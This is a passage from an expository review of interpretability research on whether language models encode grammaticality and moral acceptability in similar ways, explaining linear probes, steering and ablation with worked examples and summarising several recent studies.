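# Do language models encode moral and social acceptability the way they encode grammaticality?

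## What is being compared, and how activations are read and changed

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. As it processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers study to find out what information about the passage the network holds. They can often tell from the activations alone whether a sentence is grammatical, and they have also looked there for signs of whether an act fits its social setting and whether it is morally right. Philosophers compared moral and grammatical judgment in people long before anyone could examine a language model's activations. In models, researchers make the comparison by measuring activations, and what they can conclude depends a good deal on how they measure them.

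### One sentence and its variants

Changing one word in the sentence "The guest thanks the host after dinner" can make it unacceptable in three ways. "The guest thank the host after dinner" breaks a rule of standard English. "The guest tips the host after dinner" is grammatical but describes a rude act, at least if the dinner was at the host's home. "The guest robs the host after dinner" is also grammatical but describes a crime.

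Only "thank" affects grammaticality, which is whether a sentence follows the rules of its language, regardless of what it means or how common it is. Nobody can observe grammaticality directly, so linguists collect judgments of acceptability, meaning how natural a sentence seems to people. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) points out that these judgments come in degrees, but he leaves open whether grammaticality does too. Acceptability depends on grammaticality, but also on plausibility and context. "The dinner thanks the guest after the host" follows every rule, yet most people would rate it low because it is implausible. In experiments Lappin describes, reading a passage of text first led people to rate bad sentences higher and good ones lower, even when the passage was unrelated to the sentence and the sentence's grammar was unchanged.

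String probability is the probability that a model gives to a sequence of words. Researchers have mostly used it to test models' grammar on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, such as the "thanks" and "thank" versions above. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Critics object that probability also depends on many things besides grammar, and Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, list several, including word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge. For example, "The guest thanks the hierophant after dinner" is as grammatical as the original but far less probable.

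One can correct for some of this. A score called SLOR, which Lappin discusses, takes the log probability of a sentence S under the model, subtracts the log probability the sentence would have if its words were drawn independently according to their frequency, and divides by the sentence's length:

SLOR = (log P_model(S) − log P_unigram(S)) / |S|

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seven-word original has a log probability of −28 and a word-frequency term of −49. Its score is (−28 + 49)/7 = 3. Substituting "hierophant" might lower the two terms to −37 and −58, which would leave the score at 3. In experiments from 2017 that Lappin reviews, the best model's corrected scores correlated with human acceptability ratings at 0.53. But the correction removes only the effects of length and word frequency. "The guest robs the host" may still score below "The guest thanks the host" because guests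 seldom rob their hosts, even though both sentences are equally grammatical.

The remaining two properties belong to the act, and to the sentence only insofar as it describes the act. Social appropriateness is whether an act fits what is expected in a given setting, for a given role. Leaving a tip becomes polite if the dinner is at an American restaurant and the tip is for a waiter instead of the host. Moral acceptability is whether an act is judged right or wrong, and robbery is just as wrong in a restaurant. Psychologists have tried to turn this contrast into a test, in which people supposedly treat moral rules as holding everywhere, regardless of what an authority permits, and treat conventions as local and changeable. Whether people's answers divide this clearly is disputed, and many acts, such as mocking the host in front of her children, are both rude and wrong.

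### The comparison in moral philosophy

The comparison between moral and grammatical judgment goes back at least to John Rawls. Native speakers can tell good sentences from bad without being able to state the rules, and linguists need theory well beyond schoolroom grammar to state them. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls this "a useful comparison" for describing our sense of justice, which he expects to require similarly elaborate principles. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, proposes that people have an innate moral faculty, with rules and concepts that generate their intuitions about particular acts. He argues that the properties of moral judgment imply such a grammar and, using a form of argument from Noam Chomsky, that children's moral knowledge goes beyond what their experience could have taught them. He attributes people's intuitions about trolley problems to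 tacit knowledge of two legal rules, the prohibition of intentional battery and the principle of double effect. He rates the initial evidence as "at least modest support". Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob published a critical reply the same year. Dupoux (2008), in *Le langage et son acquisition*, summarises their position that moral intuitions have an automatic, biologically determined part but also interact deeply with a person's beliefs, which depend on that person's place in society. Jacob and Dupoux (2008), in *Developmental Psychology*, add that morality may rest on several specialised systems, "none of which is intrinsically moral". A later review, *Moral Nativism* (2017), finds little evidence that moral judgments follow the model of principles and parameters, the view that languages differ only in how they set a fixed list of options. It allows that the brain seems somehow prepared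 to learn moral rules.

The argument about innateness does not carry over to language models, which have no infancy and no evolved faculty, but the suggestion about several systems does. A probe that separates right acts from wrong ones might be tracking something specifically moral, or it might be tracking a blend of harm, obstruction and unpleasantness that happens to sort the test sentences correctly. Rawls also notes that someone who finds a theory of justice attractive may revise his judgments to fit it. A speaker of standard English is very unlikely to accept "The guest thank the host" because a linguist has shown him a simpler rule, so we should be wary of expecting moral and grammatical judgments to match too closely.

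### Activations, layers and kinds of model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token, and Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096. Each of the model's layers then updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so the vector at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. The activations are the vectors at each layer. The model uses the last token's vector from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

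A model produces a vector for each token at every layer, so a researcher has to choose which ones to read. Li and Kim use the final hidden layer and usually take the vector at the sentence's closing punctuation mark. When they know the word at which a sentence becomes ungrammatical, they also read the activations at that word and at the token just before it.

A base model is trained only to predict text. It will continue a sermon, a ransom note or a forum quarrel in the same style, and nothing in its training singles out one of those voices as its own. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on conversations and on feedback about its answers, until it reliably answers as an assistant.

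### Reading a property: the mean-difference probe

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some property of the text from the activations. One of the simplest is the mean-difference probe, which Li and Kim call mass-mean probing. Collect the activations for a set of acceptable sentences and for a set of unacceptable ones, average each set, and subtract:

θ = mean(acceptable) − mean(unacceptable)

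The result, θ, is a direction: a line in activation space along which the property increases. To score a new sentence with activation vector x, multiply θ and x number by number, add up the products (this is the dot product θ·x) and squash the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score above 0.5 counts as acceptable, which is the same as saying that θ·x is positive.

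Suppose activations have only two dimensions. Two acceptable sentences have activations (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1), and two unacceptable ones have activations (−3, 0) and (−1, −2), with mean (−2, −1). Then θ, the difference between the means, is (4, 2). A new sentence at (1, −1) gets θ·x = 4 − 2 = 2 and a score of σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so the probe classifies it as acceptable. A sentence at (−1, 1) gets θ·x = −2 and a score of about 0.12, so the probe classifies it as unacceptable. The score of 0.88 doesn't mean the probe has an 88% chance of being right, because the method doesn't adjust the length of θ to match the probe's accuracy. Doubling θ would make every score more extreme without changing any classification.

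The four training vectors in this example average to zero. The arithmetic depends on this because the boundary between the classes runs through the origin. Real activations have to be centred first. Li and Kim do this by subtracting from each vector the average for its token, which also prevents a probe from succeeding just by distinguishing full stops from question marks.

A weakness of this recipe is that θ picks up every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. Suppose the first number in the example tracks grammaticality, the second tracks how common the words are, and the acceptable training sentences happened to use more common words. An ungrammatical sentence made of very common words might then have the activation (−1, 3). Its score would be σ(−4 + 6) = σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so the probe would classify it as acceptable.

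Accuracy on the training sentences doesn't mean much either, because some plane will nearly always perfectly separate 1,600 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, however they are labeled. Li and Kim therefore fit each probe on 1,600 sentences, test it on unseen sentences, and repeat this 100 times with different random samples. They then do the same with shuffled labels, and count a probe as successful only if it beats the shuffled version significantly and by at least 5%. They chose that threshold by testing probes on the token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is no grammatical difference to find. The margins there ranged from −2.62% to 1.65%.

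More complicated probes would often score higher, but a simple probe has less capacity to learn the distinction on its own, so its success is better evidence that the activations already encode the distinction.

### Changing activations: steering and ablation

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its output changes:

x → x + αθ

The number α sets how far the activation moves along θ, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. With θ = (4, 2) and α = 0.25, the rejected sentence's activation moves from (−1, 1) to (0, 1.5). Its dot product with θ rises from −2 to 3, and its score rises from 0.12 to 0.95. The later layers then use the altered vector.

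Ablation removes what the activations carry along the direction, by subtracting the part of x that lies along θ:

x → x − ((θ·x) / (θ·θ)) θ

For the accepted sentence at (1, −1), θ·x is 2 and θ·θ is 16 + 4 = 20, so we subtract a tenth of θ, or (0.4, 0.2). That leaves (0.6, −1.2), whose dot product with θ is zero, so the probe's score is now 0.5, midway between the two labels. Subtracting the same amount again gives (0.2, −1.4) and a dot product of −2, which reverses the probe's reading instead of erasing it.

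Steering is needed even when a probe works, because a probe shows only that the information is present. A probe could classify every sentence correctly using information that plays no part in the model's output. Suppose that the next layer in the two-dimensional example reads only one quantity from x, the first number minus twice the second. For the sentence at (1, −1), it gets 1 + 2 = 3. Steering with α = 0.25 moves the sentence to (2, −0.5) and raises the probe's score from 0.88 to over 0.99. The layer still gets 2 + 1 = 3, because it reads a direction at right angles to θ, so nothing downstream changes.

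Interventions can also mislead. A large α can push activations to values that never occur when the model processes ordinary text, so a change in output may show only that the intervention damaged the model. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is also ambiguous, because the model may encode the same information along a second direction that the researcher did not remove. Results are more convincing when small pushes produce graded changes in the expected behaviour and leave other abilities intact, and when pushes of the same size in random directions do not have the same effect.

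### Whose judgment, and what counts as behaviour

Suppose a probe gives a high moral score to this line from a story: "'Serves her right,' said Ned, when he heard that the guest had robbed the host." The score may simply reflect Ned's approval of the robbery. His approval is an example of the author's judgment, which is what the writer of a text, or a speaker in it, would call acceptable. Any good predictor of text needs to track this judgment, because what Ned will say next depends on what he approves of.

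A probe could instead be reading the judgment of a persona, a character or viewpoint that the model has taken on through instruction ("answer as a pirate would") or training. A chat model with no other role has a default persona, the Assistant. People who ask about a chat model's values usually mean the Assistant's judgment. A base model has no such default, so even an accurate probe on a base model cannot be reading the Assistant's judgment.

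Grammar raises the same problem, though it is easier to overlook there. In the traditional dialect of Norfolk, "The guest thank the host" is correct. A probe trained on labels from standard English measures conformity to standard English, and a speaker of that dialect would label some sentences differently.

A model's policy is separate from all of these judgments. It is what the model tends to say, choose or do in a given context, written π(y | c), the probability of output y in context c. A model's activations may accurately represent an act as wrong, by the Assistant's standards or anyone else's, and the model may still carry out the act when a user asks. The definition includes the context c because the same model can act differently when its instructions change or when it is writing fiction.

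### Six tests of encoding "the same way"

Whether a model encodes two norms in the same way involves several questions, and the evidence for a norm can be strong on some and weak on others. Six tests cover most of what researchers have tried to find out.

1. A linear probe finds the norm. The probe has to work on new sentences and beat a probe with shuffled labels. For grammaticality this much is well established.

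2. The probe generalises across kinds of violation. A grammar probe that has seen only agreement errors, like "the guest thank", should also catch scrambled word order. Likewise a moral probe trained on theft should recognise betrayal, and one trained on table manners should be of some use in an office.

3. The probe is not reading a correlated property. For grammaticality the obvious suspects are string probability and plausibility. For morality they include how unpleasant the words are, so useful test cases pull the two apart: "The surgeon cuts the child open" sounds terrible and is usually fine, while "The guest flatters the host to keep her from checking the safe" sounds pleasant and is not. Li and Kim build this test and the previous one into a single hypothesis, that a real encoding of grammaticality should carry over to other grammatical phenomena and should not carry over to properties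 that merely go along with it.

4. The norm is separate from other kinds of good. A robbery should not make a sentence less grammatical. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that in some models moral value nonetheless leaks into ratings of grammar: across 68 items, Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of grammaticality correlated with its ratings of morality at 0.48.

5. Changing the norm's direction changes behaviour. Here the two norms need different yardsticks. Steering against grammaticality ought to produce broken sentences, or at least make the model more willing to accept them. For moral acceptability a change in the model's verdicts is weaker evidence than a change in its choices, because a model can go on choosing as before while describing its options in harsher words.

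6. The reading stays fixed when the viewpoint changes. Let Ned tell the story, or instruct the model to answer as a thief, and "The guest robs the host after dinner" is as well-formed as it ever was, provided that the language variety stays the same. If the moral reading of that sentence rises when Ned takes over, as probe readings can when the persona shifts, then the probe has been tracking somebody's approval of the robbery, and one still has to find out whose.

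## How language models represent grammaticality

Language models usually assign the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. A standard test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, and each set covers one kind of grammatical contrast. Base models with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) typically choose the grammatical sentence in 75% to 80% of the pairs. Linguists disagree about what this shows. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox et al., 2025) quotes a critic who calls the distinction between likely and grammatical sentences "entirely foreign" to language models. On this view, a model that prefers "the guest thanks" to "the guest thank" has learned only that people write the first more often.

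An ungrammatical sentence can be more likely than a grammatical one. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks the agreement rule, but people often make this mistake because the plural "cabinets" comes just before the verb. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) contrast this sentence with a longer, grammatical and almost certainly rarer one about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. A model that predicts text well should assign a higher probability to the mistake than to the rusty key sentence. This leaves open whether the model's activations also encode which sentence breaks a rule.

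### The message and its wording

In the account that Hu and colleagues propose, a writer starts with a message m and puts it into words, either by the rules (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s adds up every way of arriving at it:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g

They assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, that errors are rare, and that a faulty string usually resembles the correct wording of the message behind it. A single message then accounts for most of a typical string's probability, and the sum reduces to a product: how likely the message is, times how likely that wording is, given the message. In logarithms,

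log P(s) ≈ log P(m) + d · log(ε/K)

where d is the number of errors in the string, ε is the small probability of making an error, and K is the number of different errors a writer could make at each step. A grammatical sentence has d = 0, so its probability depends on its message alone.

Their example uses the fact that people on Earth mention one moon far more often than several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the message behind "The moon emerges" has a probability of one in a million, that the message behind "The moons emerge" has a probability of one in ten billion, and that a single error divides the probability by a thousand. "The moon emerge" then has a probability of one in a billion, ten times that of the grammatical "The moons emerge". GPT-2, a small model from 2019, does rank these two strings this way. Comparing a minimal pair, such as "The moon emerge" and "The moon emerges",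 isolates the effect of the error because both strings have the same message, whose probability cancels out.

Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated. The difference between them also correlated with the difference in people's acceptability ratings. In English, that second correlation was weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning, as the account also predicts. The Chinese ratings showed no clear pattern of this kind.

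The account also predicts that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should overlap heavily in probability when they are taken out of their pairs and their messages vary freely. The AUC measures this overlap as the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, with 0.5 being chance level. GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B were right on about 80% of minimal pairs, but their AUC on the pooled sentences never exceeded 0.75, even with SLOR's correction for length and word frequency.

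The moon example shows that even a model with a flawless grammar would have to assign some ungrammatical sentences a higher probability than some grammatical ones. Probability can therefore reflect grammatical knowledge without the threshold between good and bad sentences that some critics had argued should exist. By the same reasoning, success on minimal pairs doesn't show that a model represents what the errors have in common, because it could pass all 67 BLiMP sets by learning 67 separate patterns.

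Human acceptability ratings don't settle the matter either, because plausibility influences both the ratings and the models' probabilities. Lappin reports recent experiments in which several open models' normalised log probabilities correlated closely with people's ratings, at 0.72 to 0.79.

One could also ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical, but Hu and colleagues object that a model might represent the same grammar and be unable to answer if its training data never included the word "grammatical". Small changes in the procedure also affect the results. Lappin describes a test of agreement in sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", on which GPT-2 and a similar model scored below chance. In a later experiment on nested sentences like this one, a larger model, Chinchilla, did at least as well as people once its prompt contained two worked examples.

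### A probe trained on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues looked for grammaticality in the activations of six base models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the linguists' benchmarks for testing, they made their own training data. They damaged each of 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and Project Gutenberg's books by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. Insertion, for example, turned "Analysts agreed" into "Democratization Analysts constructed agreed".

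Labels made this way are a bit noisy, because a published sentence can contain a mistake and a damaged one can still be grammatical. Wang and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judge 5,000 sentences of each kind. It accepted 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the damaged versions.

They used a logistic probe, which scores sentences as the mean-difference probe does but with weights fitted to best predict the labels. They read the activations at each sentence's last token and chose the layer that worked best on held-out damaged sentences, generally one near the middle of the model.

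The errors in the benchmarks are very different from this damage. A typical BLiMP error is "The cats licked itself", and CoLA, a set of single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, includes some subtle errors. The probe still generalized to both benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, string probability ranked the correct sentence higher in 78% of BLiMP pairs, and the probe did so in about 84%. When the BLiMP sentences were classified individually, the AUC was about 0.60 for string probability and 0.76 for the probe. On CoLA, it was about 0.69 for string probability and just over 0.81 for the probe.

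The probe's advantage over string probability varied by grammatical phenomenon. In the same model, the probe reached an AUC of 0.94 on agreement between determiners and nouns ("this guest", "these guests"), but only 0.64 on quantifiers, where string probability reached 0.63. On pairs that tested ellipsis, the omission of words that the context supplies, string probability did better than the probe, getting 86% of pairs correct against 78%.

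Transfer also worked in the other direction. Probes trained on BLiMP's errors separated damaged sentences from intact ones with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. These scores are less impressive because a sentence with "Krenz" inserted in the middle differs from ordinary text in many ways besides grammar.

The probe might therefore have learned to detect nonsense from the damaged sentences. To check, Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". String probability did substantially better than the probe on these pairs, reversing the earlier ranking. The probe may still respond to plausibility, but if it were only a better detector of odd sentences in general, it should have beaten string probability here too.

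The probe's scores and string probability correlated at 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and the benchmark. Wang and colleagues call this correlation weak in their abstract and moderate in their discussion. Some correlation is inevitable, because grammatical errors lower both scores. The activations do contain information about probability, because a separate linear probe on the last token accounted for 51% to 68% of the variation in sentences' average log probability. But adding string probability as an input to the grammaticality probe did not consistently improve its performance. The probe may therefore use probability to some degree, but its scores do not simply reproduce it.

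The English probe also worked in six other languages, without any further training. The results for Gemma-2-9B, the strongest of the models, show the pattern (all figures are AUC):

| Test language | String probability | English-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

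String probability still did better on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models that Wang and colleagues tested on other languages. Probes trained on one of the other languages also transferred poorly, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the models' training and therefore their activations. But they trained these probes only on Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, and used the foreign-language benchmarks instead of damaged text, so language may not be the only reason the probes transferred poorly.

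### How far one direction reaches

Li and Kim asked how many kinds of error a single direction can cover, using the simpler mean-difference probe, which has no fitted weights. They tested 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters and judged success by the shuffled-label test described earlier.

In their first experiment, they computed the direction from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, which illustrate many different rules. They then tested it on the 67 sets in BLiMP. The direction succeeded on 9 sets (13.4%) in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on at least 27 in every other model, including 63 (94.0%) in Qwen3-14B.

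Li and Kim also compared the probe with string probability on minimal pairs. String probability did better in small models, by up to 13.4 points, while the probe did better in some larger models, by up to 6.89 points. Wang and colleagues found a more consistent advantage for probing, but they fitted their probe's weights and picked the best layer, whereas Li and Kim always used the last layer.

The second experiment tests generality more strictly. Li and Kim fitted a probe on one BLiMP set at a time and tested it on each of 40 sets, giving 1,600 combinations per model. For example, a probe might be fitted on sentences with words like "ever", which are fine in "No guest has ever thanked the host" and wrong in "A guest has ever thanked the host", and then tested on errors of verb agreement. At the end of the sentence, the success rate ranged from 7.81% of combinations in Pythia-14m to 94.38%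 in Llama-3.1-8B. When they left out all combinations within the same grammatical phenomenon, the rate fell by only 2.2 percentage points on average. The 67 separate habits cannot easily explain this, because if each kind of error affected the activations in its own unrelated way, a direction computed from one kind would not help classify the others.

Probes were still more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on, by 6.64% on average at the end of the sentence and by 14.0% at the word where the sentence first goes wrong. This suggests that the activations carry more detail about the particular error at the faulty word, and that a larger share of the information remaining at the full stop is common to all errors. Some of the advantage arises because test sentences for the same rule tend to have similar lengths and vocabulary. Correcting for this similarity lowered the accuracies but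 left them well above those of the shuffled probes.

Success is a lenient measure, however, because a probe that is right 56% of the time counts as successful if its shuffled counterpart is right 50% of the time. In the five models with the strongest results, average accuracy in English was 66.6%, so the probe still misclassified about one sentence in three. Li and Kim have found a tendency that holds across many kinds of error, but it does not cleanly separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that using other layers or fitted weights may improve accuracy further.

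### Taking out probability and plausibility

Li and Kim also had to show that their direction did not simply track probability. For each model, they drew the ungrammatical training sentences from the most probable 20% and the grammatical ones from the least probable 20%. A probe that learned to track probability from this training set would classify ordinary sentences backwards.

The reversal hardly changed accuracy. The largest loss in any model was 3.19 percentage points, and the largest gain was 6.12. Selecting sentences the opposite way, so that probability and grammaticality agreed more than usual, changed accuracy by between −2.61 and +1.53 points. Only the smallest models had noticeably fewer successful probes after the reversal. This is about the best evidence available that the direction doesn't depend on probability, because the probe could easily have learned to track probability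 instead of grammaticality.

Separating grammaticality from other influences on acceptability is harder. Li and Kim assembled 26 datasets of grammatical sentences that differ in other ways, including plausibility, truth, how easy the sentence is to imagine, and how pleasant its content is. Grammaticality probes succeeded on 11.2% of these tests, and probes for the other properties succeeded on 11.5% of the grammaticality tests. By comparison, probes for one grammatical contrast succeeded on 55.9% of the tests for other grammatical contrasts. So there is some overlap between grammaticality and the other properties. It was largest in GPT-2 Large, where a few of the 26 datasets account for it.

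A second comparison used sentences like "The dinner thanks the guest", which are grammatical but absurd. If the probes measured acceptability in general, they should distinguish this sentence poorly from "The dinner thank the guest", since readers would reject both. Li and Kim trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones. Accuracy fell by only 1.06 points on average, and 90.2% of the probes that had succeeded on plausible sentences also succeeded on implausible ones.

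Finally, they removed the overlap directly. If θ is the grammaticality direction and φ is the direction for some other property, the part of θ that lies along φ can be subtracted:

θ_new = θ − ((θ·φ) / (φ·φ)) φ

This is the ablation formula applied to the probe instead of the model's activations. In the earlier example, θ was (4, 2), with the first number tracking grammaticality and the second tracking how common the words are. That probe wrongly gave a score of 0.88 to an ungrammatical sentence made of very common words, at (−1, 3). Let φ be (0, 3), a direction for common words. Then θ·φ is 6 and φ·φ is 9, so we subtract two thirds of φ, or (0, 2), from θ, which leaves (4, 0). The sentence's dot product is now −4 and its score is about 0.02, so the corrected probe classifies it as ungrammatical.

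Li and Kim did this twice, once with φ as the average of the 26 non-grammatical directions and once with whichever of the 26 was most similar to θ. Both corrected probes performed much like the original, except in some of the smaller models. As a control, they subtracted the average of 26 directions taken from other grammaticality probes, and the resulting probe could no longer distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This shows that the subtraction can make a probe fail when it removes the information the probe relies on.

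However, each correction in this test removes only one direction, and 26 properties can span as many as 26. Averaging them may cancel out much of what is distinctive about each, and Li and Kim's second version removes only the closest one. Removing all 26 at once would be more convincing. The datasets also don't vary moral content, although *Value Entanglement* reports that moral value affects some models' ratings of grammaticality.

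The last experiment tested the five strongest models on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. Probes fitted and tested within the same language averaged 61.4% accuracy, somewhat below English. When Li and Kim fitted probes on English and tested them on the other languages, the probes for the two Llama models did only slightly worse, but those for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B failed in most of the cases where same-language probes had succeeded. A model can therefore learn a grammaticality direction that several languages share, but some capable models apparently don't.

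Even this partial sharing would have been surprising a few years ago. Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020) wrote four of the test sets for *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* to find out whether learning several languages together helps a model with the grammar of each. The older type of network they trained did worse with more languages. Its average accuracy on Russian agreement fell from 85% when trained on Russian alone to 76% when trained on five languages.

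### What happens when researchers intervene

Both Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim read activations without changing them, so their results don't show whether the model uses the information their probes find. Li and Kim note that this information need not affect the model's output probabilities. They don't know why the direction forms. One possible explanation, which others have proposed for true and false statements, is that ungrammatical sentences tend to appear together in the training data, so detecting one helps the model predict more of them.

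In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) intervened on particular pieces of syntax, using a method borrowed from brain imaging. They call a single number in a layer's activation vector a unit. For each of BLiMP's 67 contrasts in each of seven models, they found the 1% of units whose size differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The selection was fairly stable, since repeating the search on two separate halves of the sentences gave sets of units that overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the contrast. They then set the selected units to zero and tested the model on held-out sentence pairs.

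Zeroing the units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for the same number of random units. The units therefore contribute to the models' preference for grammatical sentences. The drop ranged from 20.91% in Gemma-3-4B to 0.76% in DeepSeek-LLM-7B, where the effects were inconsistent.

Contrasts shared only some of their units. Subject-verb agreement, agreement between determiners and nouns, and agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and their antecedents had 15% to 23% of their units in common, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other kinds of syntax. Contrasts involving quantifiers shared very few units even with one another. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 contrasts. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52.

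This can be consistent with a single direction that covers most kinds of error, because a direction can run through thousands of units. For a probe to transfer from one kind of error to another, the two kinds only need to shift the activations partly the same way, and many small shifts among the other 99% of units would be enough. Wang and colleagues found that a probe can detect ungrammaticality to some extent even from small random samples of units, which lends this explanation some support. The concentrated units may check a particular rule, while the spread-out signal indicates that some rule has been broken. This is a guess that neither study tests.

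Kryvosheieva and colleagues also mention two related studies from 2025. Boguraev and colleagues intervened on filler-gap constructions, in which a word like "who" stands in for a phrase missing later in the sentence ("Who did the guest thank?"), and described mechanisms that several of these constructions share. Duan and colleagues removed units that respond selectively to particular syntactic errors, which made grammatical sentences less predictable to the model. Both results concern mechanisms for specific constructions, and Duan's doesn't show whether the removed units handle errors as such or are needed for fluent English in general.

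In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for a general error signal and tried to remove it. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Each feature is meant to represent one recognisable thing. In six models with up to 9 billion parameters, they picked the features that responded more strongly to ungrammatical sentences than to their grammatical counterparts and set those features to zero.

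If those features penalise errors, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable than removing random features does, leave the probability of grammatical sentences roughly unchanged, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. Hardy and Padó required all three conditions to hold together for each of 13 grammatical phenomena.

The first condition often held, but the second mostly failed because the same features also affected grammatical sentences. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 features raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 on average, and that of grammatical ones by 0.23. The difference was larger for filler-gap constructions, at 0.59 against 0.20, but the grammatical sentences still changed too much to meet the second condition. Across all six models, only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2, met all three conditions.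 No feature was shared by all the grammatical categories.

This is evidence against a small set of dedicated error detectors. It is weaker evidence against Li and Kim's direction, which could be spread over many features, none of which responds only to errors. Hardy and Padó similarly allow that the autoencoders may have merged the relevant features into others, or that the signal may extend over several layers, while each ablation changed only one.

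None of these studies steers a general grammaticality direction. Li and Kim's direction would be a poor candidate as it stands, because they took it from the last layer, usually at the final punctuation mark. Adding it there could change only the model's prediction of what follows the sentence, when the sentence's grammar is already settled. A better test would compute the direction in a middle layer, where Wang and colleagues' probes worked best, and add it at every token while the model writes. Steering towards the ungrammatical side should then produce many kinds of errors, in agreement, word order and the placement of words like "ever", and stronger steering should produce more of them. Steering by the same amount along a random direction or a plausibility direction should not produce these errors. If only agreement errors increased, the direction would look less like general grammaticality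 and more like the shared agreement units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found.

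## How language models represent moral acceptability

In *Language Models have a Moral Dimension* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues described a direction along which actions run roughly from wrong to right in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed a vector for each question. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. The first direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation. It ordered the verbs from bad to good and the next few directions did not, so the researchers took it to be the moral direction. They scored other phrases by taking the dot product of each phrase's vector with this direction, then rescaling the result so that "kill people" scored −1. The scores agreed well with yes-or-no answers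 from 29 students and 234 people online. The questions included the same verb in different contexts, such as "kill" and "kill time".

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023), Hämmerl and colleagues applied the method to multilingual models in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. The models' moral scores differed between languages, but these differences did not necessarily match differences in human opinion. A model can therefore have a moral direction in a language even if its scores don't match the views of that language's speakers.

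Researchers have since turned to models that write text. They usually compute moral directions from labelled sentences, instead of assuming that the largest source of variation is moral. Many look for several moral directions, and some add them to the model's activations to see how its answers change.

### Moral topics and moral verdicts

A moral probe learns whatever distinction its training labels make. "The guest robs the host" and "The guest protects the host" are both about harm, but only the robbery is wrong. A probe for moral topic should therefore group the two sentences together, while a probe for moral acceptability should separate them.

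Some of the most detailed recent studies measure moral topic, using moral foundations theory. The theory holds that people's moral concerns fall into a few basic kinds: care versus harm, fairness versus cheating, loyalty versus betrayal, authority versus disobedience, and sanctity versus degradation. Some versions add liberty versus oppression. Other psychologists argue that all of these concerns are based on perceived harm.

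In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six foundations, using three base models from the OLMo family, the largest with 7.3 billion parameters. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and 8 for testing. Each pair matched a sentence about that foundation with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The probes therefore learned to tell moral content from neutral content, not right from wrong.

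In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started with a standard set of one-sentence scenarios from psychology and had another model write more until each of five moral foundations had over 200. A sixth set described breaches of mere convention. To find the direction for loyalty in a model's activations, for example, they subtracted the average activation for the breaches of convention from the average for the loyalty scenarios. Since both sets describe people misbehaving, the direction tracks the kind of misbehaviour and is little help in telling whether an act is acceptable at all.

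### Perfect scores from easy contrasts

In Reblitz-Richardson's 1B model, each of the six probes classified every test sentence correctly at its best layer. Li and Kim's grammaticality probes classified only about two-thirds of sentences correctly when they had to cover many kinds of error. This difference does not necessarily mean that models encode morality more clearly than grammar.

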